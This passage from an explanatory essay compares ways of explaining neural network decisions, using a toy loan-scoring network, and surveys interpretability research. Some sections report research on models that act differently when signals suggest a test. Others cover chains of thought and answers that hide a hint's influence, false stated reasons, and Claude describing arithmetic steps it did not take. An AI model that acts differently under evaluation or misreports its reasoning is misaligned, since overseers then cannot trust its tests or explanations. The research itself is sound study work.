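TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four datasets, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. For protein-coding DNA, they used about 10 tests on average, compared with 155 for C4.5's. But for promoters, TREPAN's tree contradicted the network in one case out of seven. The networks also had a single hidden layer of at most 40 units, so we can't apply these figures to today's deep networks.

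Later programs have extended the idea. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) notes that TREPAN could handle only two classes, and lists ANN-DT and DecText among the tree extractors that apply to any black box. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) describes several extensions of TREPAN, including one to problems with more than two classes. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) uses the approach to study gender bias in BERT-based language models.

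A very small tree for the loan network would approve an applicant if income is at least 0.5 and debt is at most 0.4, and refuse otherwise. If applicants were spread evenly over the whole scale of incomes and debts, this tree would agree with the network on about 94% of them, but a tree that refused everybody would agree on 77%. The small tree refuses an applicant with income 0.45 and debt 0.05, even though the network gives that applicant a score of 0.8, well above the threshold. A larger tree would do better, but it could never match the network exactly, because the network's decision depends on how income compares with debt. A tree that tests one input at a time can only approximate that comparison with a staircase-shaped boundary.

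### Neighbourhoods, baselines and impossible applicants

All these methods depend on choices that the network does not determine. For LIME, the choice is how wide a neighbourhood to use. Take an applicant with income 0.5 and debt 0.6, who scores −0.1. Raising income to 0.6 lowers the score to −0.2, a slope of −1, but raising it to 0.9 brings the score up to 0.1, an average slope of +0.5. A narrow neighbourhood therefore suggests that a higher income lowers this person's score, while a wide one can suggest the opposite. Wachter and colleagues show the same reversal on a curve with a single input, where lines fitted over different ranges around the same point have slopes of opposite sign. Which range is useful depends on how large a change the person has in mind, which an automatic method cannot determine.

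For Shapley values, the corresponding choice is the baseline. Here are the values for the original applicant, at (0.8, 0.5), with three baselines:

| Baseline (income, debt) | Baseline score | Income | Debt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No income, no debt (0, 0) | 0 | 0.95 | −0.65 |
| Middle of both scales (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| A strong applicant (0.9, 0.3) | 1.0 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

In each row, the baseline score and the two values sum to 0.3. Debt is the main reason for the difference from the baseline score in the last row and irrelevant in the middle one, where the applicant's debt equals the baseline's. Each row correctly explains why the applicant's score differs from that row's baseline score, but an applicant who gets the two values without the baseline can't know which score theirs is being compared with.

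Sampling adds noise because a model-agnostic method tests only a small part of the possible inputs, and its explanation varies with the part sampled, as Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021) point out in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*. The loan example has just two orderings for the Shapley calculation. Two random draws from them, with replacement, would give the correct 0.95 for income half the time, 1.6 a quarter of the time and 0.3 a quarter of the time. If the same draws were used for debt, the two values would always sum to 0.3, so the sum would not reveal an error. More queries reduce the noise, but halving it takes roughly four times as many. Carrillo and colleagues list running time as the other main drawback of these methods. On a laptop in 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed less than three seconds to explain one output of a collection of 1,000 decision trees,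 but about ten minutes for a deep image network.

Correlated inputs cause a subtler problem. The Shapley calculation needed the network's score for someone with no income and a debt of 0.5. A lender may never see such an applicant. If so, the network was not trained to score one sensibly, yet that score counts as much as the others in the result. TREPAN can make up equally unlikely applicants because it draws each value from that feature's own distribution, ignoring correlations between features. Carrillo and colleagues describe the same fault in partial dependence plots, which show what the average output would be if everyone had a given value of one feature. A later technique, accumulated local effects, reduces the problem by averaging how much the output changes when the feature changes slightly, instead of averaging the outputs themselves.

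Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values in a way that should avoid impossible inputs. When some inputs are absent, they average the model's output over the values those inputs are likely to have, given the inputs that are present. This average is hard to compute, so in practice they assume that the inputs are independent, which brings the impossible applicants back. Oddly, the original definition can also give credit to an input that the network ignores. Suppose the lender's form also asks for a postcode, which the network does not use. If postcodes are correlated with income, knowing the postcode changes the expected score, so the postcode gets some of the credit for the score.

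### Querying language models

Outsiders have only query access to the leading commercial language models. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out that the main white-box techniques use gradients or attention weights (internal numbers that set how much a model draws on each earlier word), and that companies provide neither through their query services. It proposes a way to score whole sentences without them. The method in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) alters the prompt and uses regression to estimate how much each part affects the model's performance.

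*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) describes the procedure that follows most directly from the Shapley calculation. The procedure makes many versions of a prompt with different words left out, queries the model on each one, and measures how similar each answer is to the answer to the full prompt. Words whose omission changes the answer most get the highest scores.

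The procedure needs a similarity measure because v(S) must be a number and the model's output is text. It uses TF-IDF, which compares the words in two texts and gives common words little weight. "The loan is approved" and "The loan is not approved" differ by one very common word, so TF-IDF may treat them as nearly the same answer. Many language models also generate words partly at random, so two answers to the same prompt can differ. Leaving out words also produces prompts that nobody would write. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) reports that there is no well-founded theory of Shapley values for open-ended text. *llmSHAP* (2025) agrees that Shapley values do not carry over straightforwardly to language models, and adds that the calculation and the queries both take substantial resources. These methods are therefore less well justified than their counterparts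 for the loan network, whose output was already a number.

(One could simply ask the language model why it gave its answer. But as *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* observes, that produces a justification of the answer and does not isolate the inputs that influenced it.)

### What is left of the requirement

All the explanations in this section of why the applicant was refused came from querying the network, so the strict claim that explaining an output requires internal access is false. The counterfactual alone refutes it, since it is true of the network and identifies something the decision depended on.

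Whatever the method puts in the network's place must still be transparent, even if the network is not. Lundberg and Lee treat any explanation of a prediction as a model itself, and a model can be too complicated to follow. In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) therefore require an explanation to be both an accurate proxy for the black box and comprehensible to humans.

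How well people can understand a surrogate depends largely on its size, as Lipton's examples of deep trees and unwieldy rule lists show. Ribeiro and colleagues limit LIME to K features because nobody can be expected to understand a prediction from the weights of hundreds or thousands. But smaller surrogates usually match the network less closely. TREPAN limits the size of its trees because, in some domains, only a very large tree would be a close match. Researchers mostly guess at how large is too large. Guidotti and colleagues found that researchers use the number of rules or the depth of a tree as a stand-in for difficulty, and that none of the work they reviewed had measured how long people take to understand an explanation.

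The surrogate must be transparent in the sense that the person using it can understand it, since access to it is never a problem. The person must also understand which inputs it applies to. Someone who mistook 1 + x1 − 3·x2 for the lender's general rule could follow every step of the formula but would still be wrong about an applicant with income 0.2 and debt 0.5. Counterfactuals require the least understanding, since the reader needs to know only what "debt" means on the lender's form, but they also reveal the least about the network.

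## What inputs and outputs cannot show

More queries would reduce the sampling noise in a model-agnostic explanation, and better-chosen variations would keep impossible applicants out of it. But whatever the settings, an applicant could not tell from the explanation whether the lender runs the loan network or its four-unit twin, because both networks give each applicant the same score, though by different steps.

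### Different steps to the same score

Written out in full, the twin is

g = 2·max(0, x1) − 2·max(0, x2) + 2·max(0, x2 − x1) − max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

The twin, g, equals f whenever income and debt both lie between 0 and 1. Outside that range the two can differ, because the units for income and debt pass a number through unchanged only if it isn't negative. Suppose the lender starts accepting self-employed people and enters a business loss as a negative income. At income −1 and debt 0, f is 0 and g is 2. For anyone with a loss, g is twice the size of the loss whatever their debt, so the twin would approve everybody who lost 0.25 or more. The lender could not have discovered this from any number of queries in the old range, but anyone with the formula could have worked it out in a few minutes.

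The difference also matters for repairs. If the lender decides that the surplus of income over debt should count 1.5 times instead of twice, an engineer can lower one weight in the original network from 2 to 1.5, and the refused applicant at (0.8, 0.5) then scores 0.15. The twin has no unit for the surplus, so the engineer would have to adjust three weights together to make the same change. Lowering only the income weight would give that applicant a score of −0.1 instead of 0.15.

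In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs, however different their implementations. By that definition, f and g are not quite equivalent. Adding two units removes the difference, because max(0, x1) − max(0, −x1) equals x1 whatever its sign, and the same identity works for debt. The resulting six-unit twin equals f everywhere, so people with business losses get the same score from both. No query can tell the two networks apart, but repairs to them would still proceed differently.

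Trained networks also reach the same answers by different methods. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, report that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by a method that resembles turning the hands of a clock. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) reports that small networks of the same type, called transformers, use a method closer to the one children learn at school, working out which digits carry. Someone who sees only that a network answers 36 + 59 with 95 can't tell which method it used.

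None of this matters to an applicant who wants to know how much debt to pay off. Queries can also establish which inputs a system uses, if they vary enough. According to *One Perturbation Is Not Enough* (2026), a test that scales the inputs up or down identifies the important ones if and only if its changes cover every direction in the input space. An auditor who always raises income and debt by the same percentage learns only their joint effect, however large the percentage. In the paper's experiments, a complete set of such changes could not distinguish any of three models that take in video and text from the same model instructed to ignore the video. This result is damaging to the models, and obtaining it required no access to their internals.

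### Equal functions, equal attributions

Sundararajan and colleagues go further and argue that an attribution, which scores the inputs for their contribution to an output, *should* ignore how a network is built. Their principle of implementation invariance requires an attribution method to give each input the same score in any two functionally equivalent networks. They reason that attribution means assigning credit or blame for an output to the inputs, and that this definition doesn't refer to the implementation. They also point out that when a network has more weights than its function needs, training can end at different weights for the same function, perhaps just because it started from different random numbers. It would be odd if the reasons for refusing an applicant depended on those numbers.

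They illustrate the principle with these two small networks:

- max(0, max(0, x1) − 1 − max(0, x2))
- max(0, max(0, x1 − 1) − max(0, x2))

The two networks give the same output for every input, and at (3, 1) both output 1. DeepLift traces the difference from a baseline output back through the layers. With (0, 0) as the baseline, it credits the inputs with 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second. Shapley values are calculated only from outputs, so they must be the same for both networks. With the same baseline, they are 1.5 and −0.5.

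Apart from sampling noise, any method that only queries the network satisfies implementation invariance, and Sundararajan and colleagues credit LIME with this. They criticize LIME because it may miss a feature that matters further out if the network is flat around the input. The gradient also satisfies implementation invariance, since it depends only on the function. The methods that can violate it use the network's internals, as DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation do. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) adds to these a method that looks for interactions between inputs in a network's first layer, because that layer can differ greatly between networks that compute the same function.

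If we accept the principle, enough queries could supply everything in a correct attribution. Access to the network's internals may let us find the same attribution with much less computation.

By contrast, an explanation does better on Ayonrinde and Jaburi's explanatory faithfulness if it matches the network's intermediate values. The two standards conflict only if someone applies both to the same question. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) defends invariance by arguing that attributions might otherwise carry information about things like the architecture. That information would be a distraction in a letter to a loan applicant, but an engineer about to change the weights needs it.

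### Inputs that testers rarely try

Suppose the lender adds another hidden unit, so that the score becomes f + 50·max(0, x1 − 0.99). The added term is zero for incomes up to 0.99, then rises steeply to 0.5 at the maximum income of 1.0. An applicant with income 1.0 and debt 0.6, who used to score 0.2, now scores 0.7 and gets the loan.

A tester who draws incomes at random from the whole scale has a 1% chance per query of landing above 0.99. The chance that 100 queries all miss is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 0.37, and the tester needs 299 queries to reduce that chance to 5%. A tester who sees only approvals and refusals needs more. If debts are also drawn at random, the new unit changes the decision for about one applicant in 1,200, so a 95% chance of including such an applicant requires about 3,600 queries.

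Someone with the weights would notice the 50 immediately, because the network has only three hidden units. Nobody could find it by reading through billions of weights, but analyzing a network's internals can sometimes reveal a rare case that testing has missed. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (2023) worked out how a small network added whole numbers, used this to predict that the network would do badly on a rare kind of sum, and confirmed the prediction by experiment.

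Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, treats the problem in general. If a test case falls in the rare region with probability ε, then hitting the region at least once with probability 1 − η takes about ln(1/η)/ε random queries, or about 300 when ε = 0.01 and η = 0.05. A region that is rare in testing may be common in use. For example, a company might test a self-driving car on data with hardly any snow, then sell it to someone who drives in snow on nearly every trip.

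Let δ be the region's share of cases in use, and L the difference between the average loss inside and outside it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Srivastava proves that for any way of estimating the risk in use from m random test cases, there is a model for which the expected error is at least

(δL/4) · (1 − ε)^m

If half of the lender's future customers have incomes above 0.99, L = 1, and the tester makes 100 queries, the bound is about 0.046. The bound assumes that the model's outputs look normal outside the region and completely different inside it. It also assumes that the tester draws cases at random. A tester who chose the cases would do far better against the loan network, since the top of the income scale is an obvious place to try and one query there is enough to reveal the different outputs.

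Srivastava gives a second bound, (εL/4)(1 − mε), for testers who choose each query based on earlier answers. It applies to regions scattered over the inputs in a pattern that the tester can't guess, and it is weak, never exceeding 0.0025 when ε = 0.01. To show that a clever tester can miss a region that is rare in testing but common in use, Srivastava has to assume that there are cryptographic functions that nobody can practically reverse without a secret key. The paper also gives a sample size sufficient for an evaluator with internal access. But that evaluator may also draw cases from actual use, which would help any evaluator, so the comparison doesn't show how much internal access itself helps.

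The model's behaviour may also depend on clues that a test is under way. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks what tests can establish about whether a language model will keep to its intended norms everywhere, and proves that they can't settle it under three assumptions:

1. The tester observes only a finite set of interactions.
2. The model's behaviour may depend on signals that correlate with testing.
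3. At least two candidate models behave identically in every interaction the test covers but differently elsewhere.

No test confined to those interactions can then tell the two candidates apart. The proof relies almost entirely on the third assumption and needs only a few more lines. Santos-Grueiro calls the theorem a conditional limitation and expressly not a universal impossibility result. Evidence is still needed that such pairs occur. To show that they can, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, to comply whenever a prompt openly signalled that it was an evaluation. The model complied less reliably when the signal was implicit. Ordinary training can therefore produce a model of this kind, but one deliberate example doesn't show how often developers produce one by accident.

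The paper also shows that the difference between a model's overall behaviour in tests and in use can't exceed √(2I), where I is the amount of information the model's inputs carry about whether it is being tested or used. If nothing in the inputs separates a test from real use, I is zero and so is the difference. Realistic tests therefore help with this problem, but they can still miss a region of inputs that is rare in both.

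### Checking an explanation that the lender supplies

Loan applicants usually get explanations from the lender, which can mislead them if it controls both the model and the explanations. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024), Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg ask how much data an auditor, or a group of applicants who pool the explanations they received, would need to check them.

In their framework, the auditor gets a random sample of cases, each with the model's decision and the explanation for it. An explanation consists of a region around the case and a simple rule that should match the model inside that region. LIME explanations and gradients have roughly this form, but Shapley values don't, because it isn't clear what region they describe. An explanation counts as bad if its rule disagrees with the model on a fraction γ or more of the cases in its region. The auditor wants to estimate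 the share of bad explanations.

To judge a rule, the auditor needs to see other cases from its region, so the result depends on λ, the probability that a random case falls into the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, leaving aside logarithmic factors, about

1/ε₂² + 1/(λ · γ² · ε₁²)

cases are enough, where ε₁ and ε₂ are the auditor's tolerances for error. They also prove that the dependence on λ is unavoidable. Whatever the auditor's method, there are a model and a set of explanations for which it fails at least a third of the time unless the sample grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. With the constants in their proof, tolerances of 0.01 and a λ of one in a billion, an auditor can still fail that often with about 73,000 cases.

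Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant that the rule 1 + x1 − 3·x2 holds for everyone whose income and debt are each within 0.05 of the applicant's. That region covers 1% of the possible combinations, so if applicants are evenly spread, a sample of 1,000 will contain about ten people from it. If the form had 20 inputs instead of two, a region of the same width would cover 0.1²⁰ of the combinations, and no realistic sample would contain anyone else from it.

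The lender can't always avoid this by making the regions bigger. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct data on three concentric spheres, with a model that gives one answer on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer spheres. For a case on the outer sphere, any linear rule on a ball around it either gets at least a sixth of the ball's cases wrong or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that is less than one case in a billion. The example is artificial, and although they argue that explanations of image classifiers are similarly local, they don't measure this. They think some explanations of models with few inputs can be audited in practice.

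Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that the only way forward is an auditor with more access to the model, perhaps including its parameters or training data. The right to choose queries would be enough to check how often one explanation disagrees with the model. Their auditor has to take whatever cases turn up, but one who may submit made-up applications can place all of them inside the explanation's region. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, 738 random applications from that region are enough to estimate the rate of disagreement to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, however many inputs the form has. The lender would have to say where the region ends, and some of the made-up applicants would be unrealistic. A rule can match the model closely and still mislead people in some other way, so Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat a successful audit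 as necessary for trust but not sufficient.

### When a language model gives its own reasons

People can ask a language model why it gave an answer, and many models also write a chain of thought, a text of intermediate steps, before answering. Both the explanation and the chain of thought are outputs of the same network rather than records of its computation. It is therefore an open question whether they are faithful, meaning that they name what actually influenced the answer.

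Researchers often test this by asking a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to one of the options. When the hint changes the answer, they check whether the chain of thought mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Depending on the model, the chain of thought mentioned the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the cases where it changed the answer. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than model size did.

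Young also counted keywords and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in the answer. The gap may also arise simply because final answers are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a customer who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

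These percentages depend heavily on which classifier judges the responses. A second paper by Young, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer, and got faithfulness rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. For one model, two of the classifiers differed by 30.6 percentage points. Chen and colleagues earlier reported 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, but they used a different classifier, so we cannot tell from these numbers alone whether newer models are more faithful.

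Planted hints are also artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used standard benchmarks without hints and still found unfaithful reasoning. Models that reason at length before answering were more faithful, but not entirely.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls the validation of faithfulness an open problem, because researchers can't observe the decision process directly and have to use proxies that may capture different things. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that the existing tests don't suit self-explanations. Such tests commonly assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The loan network and its twin are a counterexample, since they make the same predictions but reason differently. The paper itself objects to the converse, that models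 that reason in the same way make the same predictions. The same language model can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, and asking for an explanation may change the answer.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoid claims about mechanism by asking whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. They took 7,000 pairs of similar questions, mostly from tables of real data on matters such as heart disease and income. A second model saw the first model's answer to one question and had to predict its answer to the other, once with the first model's explanation and once without. Their score is the share of the prediction errors that the explanation removes:

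(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, the score is about 33%. Across 18 models, including leading ones of the time such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the score ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This is some evidence that a model's explanations of itself contain information that an outside observer lacks.

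But in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight into four men rather than swerve into four women, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

A high score on this test would still not show that an explanation describes the model's steps, because a correct account of the loan network predicts its twin's scores just as well.

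A stated reason that names a specific fact is easier to test. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, gave six open-weight models a question and candidate answers, mostly things like films, each with a short profile. The models chose an answer and named what was missing from the profile of one they rejected. About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. An applicant whose bank wrongly said that the file lacked proof of income could catch the same kind of error without querying the model.

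When a model's complaint was true, Rastogi added a sentence with the missing fact, asked again, and compared the effect with that of an irrelevant sentence of similar length. When three of the models chose among four options, the fact changed their choice more often than the irrelevant sentence did (odds ratio 3.57). The difference was not statistically significant when the same models had six options, or for the other three models. The clearest finding was that an irrelevant sentence drew the choice towards a candidate more often when it was added to the profile the model had complained about than when it was added to another. Some of the effect of "fixing" a profile may therefore come from the location of the edit rather than its content.

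Users can also ask a model for a counterfactual, then make the change it describes and see whether the answer changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that the pass rate on this test rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. In the prediction test, Mayne and colleagues saw a similar rise within the Qwen 3 family of open-weight models but no clear trend among proprietary models.

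## How access to a network's internals helps to explain it

Anyone who has the loan network's weights can produce the explanations described so far, usually faster and more exactly than with queries alone. They can also tell the network apart from its twin, which they couldn't do by submitting any set of applications. Knowing how the lender designed and trained the network helps in a different way, and doesn't require having the weights.

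### Exact slopes in one pass

Estimating the refused applicant's slopes took three queries, one for the applicant as they were, one with more income and one with more debt. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, so the same procedure would take 10,001 queries. Someone who has the weights can use backpropagation instead. It runs the network once to find which hidden units are on, then works backwards from the score through those units, multiplying and adding up the weights. For the refused applicant, this gives the gradient (1, −3) without sampling.

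One backward pass through a network computes the slope of its output with respect to every input. This takes about as much computation as a few queries to the same network, however many inputs there are.

The result is also exact, whereas a slope estimated from queries depends on the step size. For an applicant with income 0.55 and debt 0.5, the gradient is again (1, −3), but raising the debt by 0.1 and querying again gives a slope of −2, because h1 switches off halfway through the step. A smaller step would give −3, but steps can also be too small. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) reports that varying an input by less than 1% of its range led to rounding problems, and the output did not change.

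The weights also show how far a slope holds. With income at 0.8, h1 stays on as long as debt is below 0.8, and h2 stays on as long as debt is above 0.2. The slope of −3 is therefore exact for every debt in between, so there is no need to guess how wide a neighbourhood to use. Solving 1.8 − 3·x2 = 0.5 also gives the counterfactual debt, 0.433, without a search.

Access to the internals reduces the work much more for some kinds of model. Exact Shapley values normally take one query for each group of inputs, or about a quadrillion queries for 50 inputs. Suppose the lender's form has 50 questions, and the network has been replaced with the small decision tree that approves anyone with an income of at least 0.5 and a debt of at most 0.4. Anyone who can read the tree can see that the other 48 inputs make no difference, so their Shapley values are zero and four queries are enough to calculate the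 values for income and debt. An outsider could not rule out that some of the 48 matter in some combination.

TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for decision trees, avoids running the tree on each group of inputs separately, even when the tree tests many inputs. It works down the branches, tracking what share of the groups would lead to each end point. For a tree with 1,000 end points and at most ten tests on the way to each, this takes on the order of 1,000 × 10² = 100,000 steps, whatever the number of inputs. Nobody has found such a shortcut for neural networks in general, where each unit usually draws on many inputs at once.

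### Passing the score back through the layers

A slope describes a small change and doesn't divide up the score. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) does divide it. It starts with the whole score at the output and passes it down layer by layer, with each unit's share going to the units that feed it, in proportion to what they put in. The share, or relevance, of unit j is

R(j) = Σₖ [ aⱼ · wⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢ · wᵢₖ ] · R(k)

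Here aⱼ is the activation of unit j, wⱼₖ is the weight from j to unit k in the layer above, and R(k) is the relevance of k. The sum in the denominator runs over everything that feeds into k, including the bias. LRP is model-specific because it needs every weight and activation and, as Roscher and colleagues note, uses the known layout of the network.

For the refused applicant, h1 put 0.6 into the score and h2 put in −0.3, so those are their relevances. The activation of h1 is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so income gets 0.8/0.3 of the 0.6, which is 1.6, and debt gets −1.0. The activation of h2 is 0.8 + 0.5 − 1, so its −0.3 goes partly to the bias:

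| | Income | Debt | Bias | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Through h1 | 1.6 | −1.0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Through h2 | −0.8 | −0.5 | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| Both | 0.8 | −1.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The figures for income and debt in the last row are the gradient multiplied by the applicant's values, 1 × 0.8 and −3 × 0.5. This form of the rule always gives that result in networks whose units use max(0, ·). An outsider who had estimated the slopes could have worked out the last row, but not the two above it. Those two rows show that debt counted against the applicant twice, once by reducing the surplus and once through h2.

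An applicant might reasonably ask what it means that 1.0 of a score of 0.3 belongs to neither income nor debt. Some versions of LRP leave the bias out of the denominator, so that the whole score is divided between the inputs. Then the −0.3 from h2 splits into −0.185 for income and −0.115 for debt, and the totals become 1.415 for income and −1.115 for debt.

Sundararajan and colleagues complain that LRP can score two functionally equivalent networks differently. In their example, this also depends on the choice about the bias. If the bias gets no share, one of their two small networks gets 1.5 and −0.5 and the other gets 2 and −1, the same scores as with DeepLift. If the bias gets a share, both networks get 3 and −1, with −1 for the bias. Scores that leave out the bias are easier to present to an applicant, but they depend on how the network is built.

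### Averaging the gradient along a path

Gradients fail as explanations where the output is flat. An applicant with income 0.3 and debt 0.4 scores 0, and the gradient there is zero for both inputs. Small changes to income or debt would not change the score, but that does not make them irrelevant to it, since an applicant with income 0.9 and debt 0.3 scores 1.0. Sundararajan and colleagues give a simpler example, the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which equals 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2 but has a gradient of zero at x = 2. They require an explanation to give a feature a nonzero score if an input and a baseline differ only in that feature and get different outputs.

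Their own method, integrated gradients, meets this requirement by averaging the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α·(x − x′)) dα

For the refused applicant and a baseline of no income and no debt, the line runs from (0, 0) to (0.8, 0.5). Income exceeds debt all the way, so h1 is always on. The unit h2 switches on when income and debt together pass 1, which happens 76.9% of the way along. The gradient is (2, −2) before that point and (1, −3) after it, so its average is about (1.769, −2.231). Multiplying by the changes in income and debt gives

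- income: 0.8 × 1.769 = 1.415
- debt: 0.5 × (−2.231) = −1.115

The two values sum to the score of 0.3. They also match the LRP figures without the bias, though in deeper networks the two methods generally give different results. For the applicant in the flat region, with the strong applicant as the baseline, income gets −0.79 and debt −0.21, which accounts for the whole difference of 1.0.

In practice, a program adds up gradients at evenly spaced points on the line. With 20 points, the loan example gives 1.4 and −1.125, which sum to 0.275. With 300 points, the sum is 0.297. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend always comparing the sum with the true difference and adding points if the gap is too big. They found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the error within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear.

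For an image with 10,000 pixels, that is as few as 20 backward passes. Someone without access to the internals would need about 200,000 queries to estimate the gradients at the same 20 points, and following even one ordering of the pixels in the Shapley calculation takes 10,000 queries. Enough queries would eventually give the same result, but for a large network, needing several orders of magnitude more computation can mean that nobody produces the explanation at all.

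The method can reveal faults in a network. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, and found that the network treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

### Finding out which steps matter

The scores above are all for inputs, but someone with internal access can also experiment on the hidden units. Switching off h2 for the refused applicant raises the applicant's score from 0.3 to 0.6, enough for a loan, so the refusal depended on that unit. Switching off h1 instead lowers the score to −0.3.

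The same experiment on the four-unit twin gives a different result. Switching off the unit that carries income lowers the output by 1.6, switching off the one that carries debt raises it by 1.0, and no unit in the twin lowers it by 0.6 when switched off. The experiment also distinguishes the six-unit version from the original, which is impossible with queries alone. It therefore establishes whether an explanation that cites the surplus describes the network's actual steps.

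Setting an activation to zero can be a crude intervention, since the rest of the network may never have received a zero from that unit in similar cases. Activation patching uses values that the network has produced itself. It runs the network on two inputs and copies an activation from one run into the other. Take the refused applicant and someone with the same income but a debt of 0.4, who scores 0.6:

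| | h1 | h2 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refused applicant, debt 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Approved applicant, debt 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Refused, with h1 copied from approved | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Refused, with h2 copied from approved | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The lower debt contributes 0.3, of which 0.2 comes through the surplus and 0.1 through h2. The 0.2 alone would be just enough for a loan, but the 0.1 alone would not. Querying the network can establish that a debt of 0.4 leads to approval, but not how much of the effect comes through each route.

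Researchers use the same kind of experiment on language models. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) mentions work that used causal mediation analysis, the family of methods that includes patching, to find out how Pythia and GPT-J did the additions in word problems. It also gives 77778 + 22222, where a carried 1 has to pass through four digits, as an example of the rare sums that the small addition network described earlier got wrong.

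### Tracing one addition in Claude

In a large language model, a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so it isn't clear what switching one off would mean. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, therefore studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic had released in October 2024, with the help of a replacement model. It substitutes 30 million "features" for the model's ordinary units. Only a few of them are active at a time, and many respond to something that a person can name, such as Texas or a sum whose last digit is 5. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, sets out the method, which goes roughly like this:

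1. Run a prompt through the model, and record which features are active and how far they fall short of reproducing the original activations.
2. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output.
3. Drop the features that contribute little, and group the rest by meaning.
4. Suppress or swap some of these groups in the original model, and check that its output changes as the resulting diagram predicts.

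For 36 + 59, the diagram had two parallel routes. In the first, which handled rough sizes, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. In the second, which handled only last digits, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together these give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

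When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They also traced the answer in this longer conversation and found that the model had used the same features. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe sums by imitating what people write about them, and separately learned to do them. Tests of self-explanations try to detect this kind of mismatch from outside the model.

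The features also affect the original model's output. The feature for last digits 6 and 9 was active in a list of scientific references, where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. So there is good evidence that the two routes exist. The evidence that the model does nothing like a carry is weaker, because the replacement model reproduces the original only in part, and the missing part could contain another route.

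Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of this research for general readers, reports a more striking case that calls for the same caution. When asked for the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of it. Failing to find a step is less conclusive than finding one, especially since Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the computation.

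### What training data and design explain

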